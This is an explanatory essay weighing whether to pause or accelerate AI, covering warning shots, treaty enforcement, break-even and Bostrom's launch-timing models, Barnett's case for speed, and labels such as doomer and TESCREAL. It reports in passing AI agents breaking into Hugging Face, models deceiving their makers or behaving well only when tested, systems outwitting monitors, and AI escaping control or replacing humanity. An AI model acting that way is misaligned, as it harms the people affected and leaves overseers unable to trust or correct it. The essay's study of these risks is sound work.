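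Having only one try doesn't by itself make failure likely. Yudkowsky cites the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that failed to stop the German invasion in 1940, but as a commenter pointed out, Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked. Yudkowsky's pessimism also depends on his claim that AI companies understand their models far less well than NASA understood its probes. He is probably right, because developers train models rather than design their behaviour part by part. This lack of understanding is a strong reason to worry about superintelligence, but it doesn't show how close today's models are to it.

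### Will warnings come first?

One common reply is that AI will cause smaller accidents before it causes a catastrophe, and that people will respond to them. The events of 2026 offer some support. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act to let the government shut down dangerous systems. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) calls the recent incidents a "warning shot to us all."

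Yudkowsky and Soares argued in *Will there be warning shots?* that the world's response to earlier warnings was "a collective shrug". That now looks too pessimistic, but their other arguments have held up better. They wrote that an AI accident people can recover from would involve a fairly weak system, so the lesson people draw from it may apply only to weak systems. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies could say they had to build better AI quickly to defend against pandemics.

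The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) quotes the kill switch bill's Republican sponsor, Nathaniel Moran: "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should". A conditional accelerationist would welcome that position. But a switch that works on today's agents won't help if a more capable system can stop people from using it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that people often fail to learn from disasters. Researchers still argue about whether Covid escaped from a laboratory, and even the possibility could have persuaded governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but it mostly didn't. By contrast, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government invaded Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a warning mainly helps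 people who already have a plan, which is a reason to write treaties before an emergency.

### Would a pause help less careful developers?

If careful companies stop, careless ones can overtake them. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* gives a recent example. When the American government made Anthropic suspend its most capable models in June 2026, the company noted that people could already reproduce the flaw behind the order in rival systems. The suspension stopped Anthropic from offering those models but didn't remove the danger.

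PauseAI's leaders answer that they want a treaty that binds everyone. Da Rui and Fournes write that the movement asks for "never a unilateral pause". PauseAI's position was less clear in 2024, when it argued for a global treaty but also said that individual countries, especially the United States, should pause right away. The objection is strong against a unilateral pause. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of China's, so a six-month pause by the United States alone would use up most of its lead.

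It is unclear whether China would sign an agreement to restrict AI development. Da Rui and Fournes note that leading Chinese scientists have repeatedly signed warnings about catastrophic risk, and that China's official AI safety framework has listed loss of control as a risk since 2025. They acknowledge, however, that Beijing is reportedly preparing to spend $295 billion on data centres. PauseAI's *FAQ* adds that a government as controlling as China's has more reason than most to fear a technology it can't control. That is plausible, but the same government might fear falling behind.

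A treaty between the United States and China to pause AI development might not stay enforceable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause during which both countries keep adding chips. With more chips, a country that cheats can train a forbidden model faster, so inspectors have less time to catch it. In one example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret if it started when the pause began, but less than six months if it started two years later. A long pause may therefore have to limit chips as well as training, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

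Their draft has a much bigger drawback. It lets members sabotage or, as a last resort, bomb the facilities of a country that is trying to build superintelligence, even if that country never signed. If intelligence agencies mistook an ordinary data centre for a secret project, they could start a war with a nuclear power. That risk might be worth taking if superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but is much harder to justify if the chance is 5 percent.

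### What would researchers study?

Another objection is that safety researchers need capable models to study, so a pause would waste much of their time. Many of the problems they worry about, such as models deceiving their makers, could not be studied in detail until models were capable enough to show them. If development had paused in 2019, researchers would have learned very little about how AI agents cooperate to break into computers.

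The people who signed the 2023 letter wanted developers to spend the pause making existing systems safer and easier to understand. *Pausing AI is Progress*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a pause would be full of research and would give people better choices about what to build next. This argument works well for a pause of a year or two, since companies replace their models long before anyone understands them. After ten years, though, researchers might well have learned most of what they could from the old models.

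The objection causes a different problem for Yudkowsky. The less experiments on weak models reveal about superintelligence, the less researchers would gain from running them during a pause. They would need to make progress in some other way, such as developing a much better theory of how these systems think. In *Are you anti-technology?*, he and Soares say they support making humans more intelligent, which might help but would probably take decades. Their position is consistent, but it requires a pause far longer than most people imagine.

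### Cautious about AI, keen on other technologies

Some people who want to stop AI support other technologies, though opponents often assume they dislike technology in general. Yudkowsky and Soares say they support nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They also think London was right to burn coal while it industrialised, though the smoke gave many people lung cancer. They object to superintelligence because building it would risk the whole human species, including people who never agreed to this.

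PauseAI claims that most of its members "consider themselves techno-optimists", but cites no survey. It also has an incentive to say so, since da Rui and Fournes list being seen as Luddites among the dangers to their movement. Yudkowsky and Soares are more convincing on this point because they admit that some of their views are unpopular with the readers they expect.

These groups also want many of AI's benefits. The 2023 letter called for a long "AI summer" in which people enjoy the systems they already have. PauseAI would exempt narrow systems, such as software that finds cancer in scans, and the draft treaty lets its agency approve larger training runs for medicine and self-driving cars. California Insider's *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* quotes ControlAI's campaign statement, which says that specialised AI boosts growth and public services. So a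 cautious person can want an AI-designed cancer drug as soon as possible and still refuse to build a general-purpose system that might design many more.

### The disagreement with conditional accelerationists

Conditional accelerationists also want benefits soon and precautions first, and would agree with much of the case for caution. They differ from people who hold more cautious stances partly in how likely they think catastrophe is. PauseAI's FAQ cites surveys in which AI safety researchers put the chance of a very bad outcome at 30 percent on average, with estimates from 2 to 97 percent. For AI researchers in general, the median was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the average to about 14 percent.

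PauseAI asks whether you would board a plane if its engineers thought it had a 14 percent chance of crashing. Almost nobody would, and few would at 5 percent. But passengers can usually wait for a safer plane, while some people who are ill now will die before a safer AI arrives. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10 percent could therefore support or oppose a pause. At 95 percent, few people would go ahead, whatever the benefits.

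Because the estimates vary so much, whether a model is released can depend largely on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence can't settle whether a new model carries a risk of 0.01 percent or 10 percent. Developers can't release it if they have to prove that it's safe, but critics can't stop it if they have to prove that it's dangerous.

The 2023 letter put the burden on developers to show that their systems are safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", which is normally the standard for convicting someone of a crime. Yet its footnote cites as precedent a much weaker standard, an international principle that AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". A surgeon can't prove that a risky operation on a dying patient is safe, but the risk may be reasonable. Conditional accelerationists can accept the footnote's standard because it lets them weigh the risk against the benefits,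 but they would have more trouble with the letter's.

Cautious people reply that governments already make drug companies and aircraft makers show that their products are safe before selling them. This is a good argument for putting the same burden on AI developers, and many conditional accelerationists would agree to that. But drug companies can produce the evidence regulators ask for, such as the results of trials on a few hundred volunteers. If Yudkowsky is right that no safe experiment resembles a real superintelligence, AI developers could never produce comparable evidence, and requiring it would amount to a permanent ban.

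Conditional accelerationists and Yudkowsky still disagree about partial precautions. Conditional accelerationists expect testing, monitoring and gradual release to make each new model safer and to show them when to stop. Yudkowsky thinks such measures help a little but leave the main problem in place. Both can be right about different systems. Monitoring would very likely have limited the damage at Hugging Face, but it could still fail against a system that understood the monitors better than the people who installed them did.

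In *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposes a compromise treaty under which countries would pause AI development if government AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable. Development would continue until the institutes objected, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence would ban it until scientists approved. Conditional accelerationists would probably accept the treaty if the institutes set their limits in advance. A cautious person would worry that a dangerously capable model might also be capable enough to pass the institutes' tests.

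## What a delay costs and what it buys

Before a government institute can call a risk from AI unacceptable, it has to know what people would lose by waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year, and advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths. If developers wait, some people will die before that help arrives, but going ahead without waiting might cause a catastrophe that kills everyone. People who disagree about how fast to go often disagree about only a few numbers, which simple arithmetic helps to identify.

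### A break-even calculation

Suppose a launch of advanced AI either saves everyone who is still alive or kills them all. The only outcome counted here is how many people alive today live to see a successful launch. Let p0 be the chance of catastrophe if developers launch now, p1 the chance if they launch after T years, and m the share of people who die of ordinary causes each year, about 0.75 percent.

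- Launching now is worth 1 − p0.
- Launching after T years is worth (1 − mT)(1 − p1).

If the risk of launching now (p0) is 20 percent, launching now is worth 0.8. About 3.75 percent of people die during a five-year delay, so waiting is worth 0.9625 × (1 − p1), where p1 is the risk after the delay. This is more than 0.8 only if p1 is below about 16.9 percent. For waiting to be better, a five-year delay therefore has to cut the risk by more than about 3.1 percentage points, and a one-year delay by more than about 0.6 points.

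The higher the risk, the less a delay has to reduce it to be worthwhile. At 80 percent, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 0.15 percentage points, because most of the people who die during that year would probably have died in the launch anyway. When the risk is below 0.75 percent, a one-year delay can't be worthwhile, because more people would die during the year than the launch was expected to kill.

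These numbers are only an illustration. The model gives no value to the years people live before the launch, or to anyone born later. It leaves out wars, pandemics, and the chance that a badly planned delay makes AI more dangerous. It also assumes that AI would prevent every death. If AI would have saved only a third of the people who die during a one-year delay, the delay has to cut the risk by only 0.2 points.

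Even if cures take ten years to reach patients after an AI is launched, launching it a year later still delays the cures by a year. Roughly as many people miss them because of the delay as would if cures reached patients immediately after launch. The delay does less harm only if something other than AI, such as the capacity to run drug trials, determines when the cures arrive.

### Counting future generations

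The answer changes completely if people who don't exist yet count as much as people who do. The Virgo Supercluster, the region of space that includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) assumed that each star could support ten billion people and calculated that more than ten trillion possible lives are lost for every second of delay in settling the supercluster.

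Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though this looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes almost nothing compared with extinction, which wastes everything. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so he estimated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years. By that estimate, a one-year delay is justified if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point, about one six-millionth of the reduction the break-even model requires.

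This is an argument for safety, though, and a delay doesn't always make people safer. If a pause handed the lead to less careful developers and raised the risk even slightly, the same arithmetic would rule it out. People also face other dangers while they wait. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching AI against those dangers, which add up year by year.

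The break-even formula can also be applied to humanity's survival if m is the yearly chance that a war or an engineered virus wipes out humanity. If that chance is 0.1 percent and the risk from AI is 20 percent, a one-year delay has to reduce the AI risk by about 0.08 percentage points to break even. That is far more than a ten-millionth of a point, but much less than the 0.6 points required for people now alive. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care only about their own survival should accept even higher risks, so Binder worried that better safety techniques might sometimes just encourage them to launch sooner.

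A democratic government would struggle to use Bostrom's 2003 argument because, as Shulman and Thornley point out in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, which voters wouldn't accept. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for road safety, is enough to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

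### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Bostrom had already noted in 2003 that someone who cares mainly about people already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, can't simply choose safety, because those people would die of old age during a long delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he works out what this view implies. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition rather than to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, while people who refuse superintelligence will all die anyway.

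He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. People have about 40 years left on average. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year, and someone who kept that rate for life would live about 1,400 years on average. If superintelligence could give everyone that death rate, launching it would raise life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

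In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader pointed out that a plan certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years has the same average result as a launch with a 97 percent risk of killing everyone. Almost everyone would call that plan monstrous. Bostrom replied that the simple model is meant to show only that launching raises life expectancy up to that level of risk, not that the risk is acceptable.

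His more useful models allow developers to wait. He supposes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, and that until the launch, people die at a rate of 1 in 40 a year. These are some of the delays he calculates:

| Share of risk removed each year | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
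| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow research makes waiting pointless, and very fast research soon finishes the job. The longest delays come in between.

Under these assumptions, developers should launch once the risk falls to (m0 − m1)/(k + m0), where m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch, m1 is the rate after it and k is the rate at which the risk falls. If research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, k is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 18.6 percent. A risk that starts at 20 percent reaches that threshold in eight months.

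These results depend heavily on the death rate of 1 in 40. Bostrom chose it so that people would have 40 years left on average, but most people die near the end of those years rather than evenly throughout them. The actual rate of 0.75 percent is less than a third of his. Using it in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 6 percent and lengthens the eight-month wait to about eleven years. That somewhat overstates the wait, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but even a rate of 1 percent gives more than eight years.

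Other assumptions also change that eight-month wait. If people value each later year 3 percent less than the one before, the wait becomes 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, they should launch immediately. If extra years matter less to people who already have many, they should wait 1.1 years. The LessWrong reader who described the plan to kill 97 percent of people also reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect future generations. Those people would wait 11 years and could still expect to live about 1,000 more.

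Bostrom considers the models' general pattern more important than their exact numbers. He sums it up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build AGI quickly and then pause before fully deploying it. He expects researchers to learn fastest just after AGI exists, when they can study the real system and use its help. In one scenario the risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, then at 25 percent a year for another year, and slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best choice is to pause for 1.3 years, which cuts it to about 10.5 percent.

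This plan is close to conditional acceleration, but it works only if the leading developer can stop at the right moment. Bostrom thinks the leader is only a few months ahead, so it couldn't pause for 1.3 years unless its rivals agreed.

He also models developers who test the system as they go and decide from the results whether to launch or wait. They do better than developers who choose a launch date in advance. Testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years in one scenario and shortens it from 6.3 to 4.2 years in another. This supports setting conditions for moving faster or slower instead of choosing a speed in advance. But the tests in his model are fairly weak, since a system with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe passes each one four times out of five.

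### Objections to counting only life-years

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected in the same discussion that ordinary people want more than long and pleasant lives. He said they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. In his view, Bostrom's surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes. Bostrom answered that he was studying one part of a larger moral view, not recommending it as the whole. He added that people who would wait for their children's sake might want to hurry for the sake of their parents.

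Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected more harshly that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Bostrom replied, correctly, that governments already care much more about living citizens than about people who might exist in future millennia. But as Habryka said, caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. Someone could give future generations a small weight and still reject most of the short delays in Bostrom's table.

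The calculation also varies from person to person. Suppose the risk is 20 percent. A one-year delay is worthwhile for a healthy 20-year-old if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, but for a patient with a one-in-ten chance of dying that year, it must lower the risk by almost 9 points. Bostrom points out that giving extra weight to people who are worse off, such as the old, sick or poor, favours speed. Some people think anyone who has reached 70 has had a full life, which would favour the young and a longer wait. But Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

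His argument about the poor assumes that they would get the treatments. If only one person in ten could afford them, the other nine would bear the same risk of catastrophe and gain nothing. Self-interest doesn't necessarily lead older people to favor speed either. In Haggstrom's *full speed ahead*, a 58-year-old writer who worries that AI will kill him before he is 65 calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

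### Getting richer and living longer

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much danger people should accept to become richer. He imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but carries a fixed chance of human extinction each year people use it. They can turn it off at any time and keep the wealth.

Judging by what people will pay to avoid dying, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or about six times what an average person consumes in a year. As people get richer, they value their lives more, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money. Jones finds that they should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. If growth is 10 percent a year and the risk is 1 percent, they should stop when the ratio reaches ten. If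 the risk is 2 percent, they should stop at five, and since the ratio is already about six, they should never turn the AI on.

How long people should run the AI depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra money stops making them better off. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, they should run it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a more sharply curved utility function that economists also use, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have accepted an extinction risk of about 4 percent.

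The second function also puts a ceiling on well-being. If the average American's well-being today is 6, infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. If we ignore the growth they would have without AI, people with those preferences shouldn't accept more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction, even for unlimited wealth.

That ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years and people valued each year equally, they could accept a risk of death of up to 50 percent. Jones says extra years are "in the same units" as the risk of death, so people can compare the two directly. Someone who wants AI mainly because it will make people richer should therefore be much more cautious than someone who expects it to cure ageing, and should find Bostrom's table less relevant.

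Jones assumes that the economy won't grow without AI. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year, and in one case the best time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. Houlden also considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most cases the pause does slightly more harm than good. It is worthwhile when people keep benefiting from extra wealth and either care a lot about the future or get the larger cut in risk. Such people would run the AI for longer, so they benefit more from making each year safer. Houlden later found a coding error in another part of the analysis, and the corrected analysis supports some pauses that the original had missed.

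People can also make AI safer by spending money rather than by delaying it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, reasons that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. If the risk is spread over twenty years, that could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year on reducing it, provided the spending is effective. In most of his scenarios, at least 1 percent of GDP is justified even if future generations are given no weight. Safety research that doesn't delay AI leaves no one to die waiting for the benefits, so people who are impatient for AI have an especially good reason to fund it.

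### Matthew Barnett's case for acceleration

Matthew Barnett, an effective altruist who co-founded an AI start-up, argues for speeding up AI because he expects it to bring faster medical progress and much greater prosperity to the billions of people alive today.

His first premise is that nobody can predict the effects of today's choices over billions of years. Experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in twenty years, and hardly anyone would accept a terrible war because somebody had calculated that it would benefit people in the distant future. He concludes that people should judge AI policy by the effects they can foresee. But the long-term effects of extinction are easier to predict than those of most events, because if everyone dies, there will be no later generations.

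Barnett then distinguishes extinction from replacement. An asteroid that killed everyone might end intelligent life from Earth for good, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would still exist and could build a civilisation and settle the galaxy themselves. Barnett thinks replacement would be a disaster for the eight billion people who died, but not the astronomical loss that Bostrom described in 2003.

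This argument works only if an AI civilisation would be worth having. Barnett expects advanced AI to be conscious, and sees no impartial reason to prefer human values to an AI's. Someone less sure might give an AI civilisation a 50 percent chance of being worthless. Replacing humanity would then lose half the future's expected value, which is still an astronomical amount. Barnett's better reply is that a delay matters in the long run only if it permanently changes the distant future. If AI will eventually take over anyway, waiting ten years just postpones the takeover.

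He also holds that the interests of living people should weigh heavily. If 10²³ possible people each count as much as a living person, then eight billion lives hardly matter, and he rejects any morality with that result. He still cares about the future, and says he probably wouldn't cure ageing if doing so raised the chance of human extinction by 40 percentage points. But giving priority to living people doesn't by itself favour faster AI development, since a catastrophe would kill them.

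He argues that the dangers and benefits of AI come from the same abilities. An AI that could invent machines capable of killing everyone could also use that technology to cure diseases. He doubts that narrow medical systems would be enough. More money for medical research in 1925 wouldn't have put MRI scanners in every hospital, because the scanners need liquid helium and a whole industry to produce it. He thinks only general-purpose AI could speed up all the industries that medicine depends on. This is a serious problem for people who hope to get cures from safe, specialised systems. But an AI that can do both good and harm isn't necessarily equally likely to do either, and how likely it is to do good depends on whether its developers have solved alignment.

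The last premise is that the risk is low and delay would hardly reduce it. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them, found the problems and fixed them. Barnett believes AI is becoming safer in the same way, and points out that newer models follow instructions better. Yudkowsky would answer that nobody can learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone. Even without that objection, learning by use doesn't clearly favour speed, because people have less time to find the problems in each model if companies release one every three months than if companies release one a year.

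Barnett accepts that some delays would be worthwhile. He would wait a year to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not ten years to cut it by one. The break-even model leads to the same conclusions. A ten-year delay has to cut a 20 percent risk by 6.5 points to break even, and wouldn't be worthwhile even if it eliminated a 5 percent risk. Someone who shares all his moral views but thinks a year of delay would cut the risk by two points should therefore want to wait.

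### Is withholding a cure a harm?

Barnett also says that a government that delays AI harms the people AI would have cured. If you have cancer and someone stops researchers from developing a cure in time, you die because of what they did. Andreessen went further and called this murder.

Critics reply that failing to help someone is different from harming them. A patient can sue a factory whose pollution caused their cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before they would have found the cure or an agency that declined to fund the research. Barnett answers that a pause is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head, because the government would be using force to stop people who want to help. His critics don't think force makes the difference. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms the patient without using force. And if someone forced a scientist to retire, the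 scientist would be the victim, not every patient who might have benefited from a later discovery.

The dispute matters because people usually demand a stronger justification for harming someone than for failing to help. If a delay harms people, its supporters have to meet that higher standard. If it only withholds a benefit, the developer has to meet it, because the developer exposes billions of people to a danger they never agreed to.

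Barnett is right that forcibly keeping a patient from an existing cure harms the patient, and a regulator who blocks a drug they know works is seriously to blame. But nobody has the cure yet here, and the project that might produce it could also kill the patient. Stopping a surgeon is less like an attack on the patient if the operation might kill everyone in the hospital. Bostrom calls the deaths a cost of delay, which is probably the best word because it counts the victims without deciding in advance who is to blame.

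### How much risk a year removes

All of these arguments depend on how much safer a delay would make AI. In the break-even model, a one-year delay must lower a 20 percent risk by about 0.6 percentage points, or 3 percent of the risk, to break even. Waiting therefore saves lives if safety research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, but leads to more deaths if it removes 1 percent.

Nobody has measured how fast a delay reduces the risk. Bostrom tries rates from zero to 99 percent a year. Jones says his figures for the risk itself are "completely made up", and Houlden assumes that a six-month pause reduces the risk by 5 or 10 percent. Barnett bases his low estimate on the history of other technologies.

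Developers could collect some evidence by recording how many serious flaws they find in each extra month of testing. If they find as many in the third month as in the first, there are probably more to find. If they find almost none, another month of the same tests won't help much. But these records would cover only flaws that the tests can detect in current models. They would be of little use for judging a much more capable system, or one that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested.

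The rate also depends on who waits and what they do with the time. A delay by one company may hardly change when dangerous AI arrives, as a later section describes in Anthropic's case. A year spent studying a finished system could remove far more risk than a year spent waiting for someone to build it. A delay can also add risk. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, developers could make a sudden leap when it ends, with no time to learn from the models in between. Then p1 would be higher than p0, and the deaths during the delay would not have made anyone safer.

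## How people place themselves, and how well the labels sort them

Matthew Barnett and a supporter of a long pause could agree about the value of every human life and still disagree about AI, because Barnett thinks a year of waiting removes hardly any risk and the pause supporter thinks it removes a lot. People would call Barnett an accelerationist and the pause supporter a doomer, as if they had opposite attitudes to technology.

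Some stances in this debate belong to real groups. E/acc has followers who display its name, the progress movement has institutes, and PauseAI has volunteers who attend rallies. But most people with an opinion about the speed of AI haven't joined any group, and any label they have may well have come from an opponent.

### Badges and insults

Adding "e/acc" to a profile is easy and shows other people who build things that you are on their side. You don't have to defend the argument from thermodynamics, or even to have read it.

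Vitalik Buterin changed what he wanted to accelerate but kept the "acc" in d/acc, so readers can tell immediately that he isn't against technology. Because the "d" stands for several things, a vaccine researcher and a cryptographer can both adopt the label while wanting different policies. That probably helps d/acc attract supporters, but you can't tell from the label whether someone would support a limit on computing power.

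Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews AI researchers off the record, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that the insult "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. People who use it picture a passive pessimist who would have blocked the Industrial Revolution. Sun thinks this matters because few people can do advanced AI research, and the young ones may avoid careful work if it looks like it's for losers. She also says the word has been very effective in Washington. Technical safety research seems to have suffered less, partly because famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm.

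The insult works by combining a forecast with a character flaw. You can answer a forecast with evidence, but it's hard to prove that you aren't gloomy. The word is also a poor guide to what someone will do, since some of the researchers Sun describes are building a technology they think might kill everyone.

Start-ups can gain status by advertising how disruptive they are. One of Sun's examples is Mechanize, which Barnett co-founded and which promotes itself with talk of replacing all human labour. Someone who knew Barnett only from that slogan wouldn't know that he argues for speed because it would save lives.

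### The TESCREAL dispute

The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the label TESCREAL for a group of ideas they consider dangerous: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to give people new abilities and much longer lives. Extropians and cosmists also want to settle space and create new kinds of minds, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists belong to a community that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better. Longtermists hold that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

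The critics argue that doomers and accelerationists share a worldview and disagree within it. Both sides claim to speak for countless future humans, and Prospect, a British magazine that uses the term as its inventors do, suggests they should be humbler about such a remote future. Its columnist would rather discuss biased software that helps decide criminal cases and welfare claims, and whose knowledge AI companies leave out of their training data. Torres adds that if paradise for trillions of people is at stake, a believer could justify doing almost anything to the people alive now.

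Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, accepts part of this. Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen agree on very little, but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will get strange quickly, and that intelligence should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. An outsider new to Silicon Valley's arguments can find the acronym useful for the same reason.

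Brennan objects that Torres treats the seven ideas as a single creed. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and many people who work on AI have never heard of these ideas. Longtermists discuss repugnant thought experiments, as moral philosophers generally do, but they usually refuse to act on the worst conclusions. They call this "getting off the crazy train". Brennan admits that they have trouble explaining why they draw the line at one point rather than another.

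Brennan also claims that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts, because anyone who thought AI might kill everyone within thirty years would worry about it. That goes too far, because how long someone would wait for safer AI depends greatly on whether they count future generations.

The stronger objection is that you can't infer from the label what anyone wants to do. It covers Barnett, who wants to speed AI up, Nick Bostrom, who leans towards building it quickly and then pausing, and Yudkowsky, who wants a ban. Brennan finishes by attacking Torres's hopes of slowing or halting technological innovation. That is a fair criticism of Torres, but it doesn't apply to critics who like technology and want more people to have a say in it.

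Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, suggest handling such disputes by working out which of a research field's claims depend on its origins, because a field with objectionable origins can still produce good ideas. A test that catches an AI system deceiving its users is useful whether or not its designer wants to settle the galaxy. Prospect reports that Andreessen has adopted the insult and calls himself a TESCREAList.

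### Maps of the debate

Bristow and colleagues wrote their paper because of another quarrel, between people who all wanted more responsible AI. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, some researchers complained that the call was distracting people from harms AI was already causing. Journalists began to describe two camps, one worried about bias and inequality, and the other about extinction. Bristow and colleagues think the camps differ mainly over how likely AI agents are to escape human control. The camp worried about extinction expects this to become possible eventually, while the other thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future.

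The paper then argues that two camps aren't enough to describe the debate. People also disagree about whether anyone can measure intelligence, whether freely downloadable models are dangerous, and how much power AI companies should have, and their answers don't divide them into the same two groups each time. Both the political left and the right include people who take rogue AI seriously and people who don't. This is probably the most accurate account of the debate, but it's hard to use because it replaces two labels with a long list of disagreements. The paper is written for people who work on responsible AI, and it does little more than list accelerationists among the other groups.

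*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), co-written by ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti, sorts experts by what they expect to happen. People who hold the dominance doctrine expect whoever first builds superintelligence to be able to disarm everyone else easily. Those who hold the extinction doctrine expect that nobody will control superintelligence, and that humanity will probably die out or lose power for good. Those who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of our work without overturning the world order or ending civilisation.

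Labels based on forecasts are much easier to apply, but two people with the same forecast can want opposite policies. For example, the belief that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others can be a reason to race or to sign a treaty. People who hold the replacement doctrine include both optimists and pessimists about how society will cope. None of the labels fits Barnett well, because he thinks AI may well end up running civilisation but doesn't think everything valuable would then be lost.

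A third approach compares the stories people tell about the future. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) uses one text to represent each of three groups: a statement from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for people worried about existential risk, Andreessen's manifesto for accelerationists, and the research philosophy of Gebru's institute, DAIR, for critical scholars. MIRI wants humanity to survive, Andreessen wants abundance, and DAIR wants technology that is accountable to marginalised communities, who should be free to refuse it.

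Oldenburg and Papyshev improve on the Silicon Valley version of the debate by including DAIR, but they use one text per group, which makes each group look more united than it is. Andreessen bases his argument on the benefits to people and Guillaume Verdon bases his on thermodynamics, and they can disagree about whether humans need to be part of the future. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that all three groups treat the course of AI as settled, although by their own account DAIR thinks people can reshape or reject it. They have no group for people who want AI quickly, but only on certain conditions.

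Sun sorts people by motive. Some researchers are optimistic about what AI will do for humanity. Others think someone will build it anyway, or want to get rich before AI leaves everyone else in a "permanent underclass". A smaller number don't mind if machines end up in charge, and one told her he was worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running things. Outside the industry, she describes a coalition of "AI populists" that includes trade unions, environmentalists, social conservatives, and people who want states to keep the right to make their own laws.

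Motives help explain why someone would build a technology they fear, which a forecast alone can't do. But nobody can check Sun's off-the-record interviews, and she doesn't say how many people hold each view. Her factions also consist mostly of people with strong feelings, so a nurse who likes her hospital's AI software and wants the next version tested properly doesn't belong to any of them.

Alliances also change with the subject. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* divides people into doomers, realists and boosters, and points out that on almost every important issue two of these groups agree against the third. Doomers and boosters both think AGI could arrive within a few years. Realists and boosters agree that extinction shouldn't be a big worry now, while doomers and realists accuse boosters of playing down serious risks. So two experts who agree on one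 question may disagree on the next.

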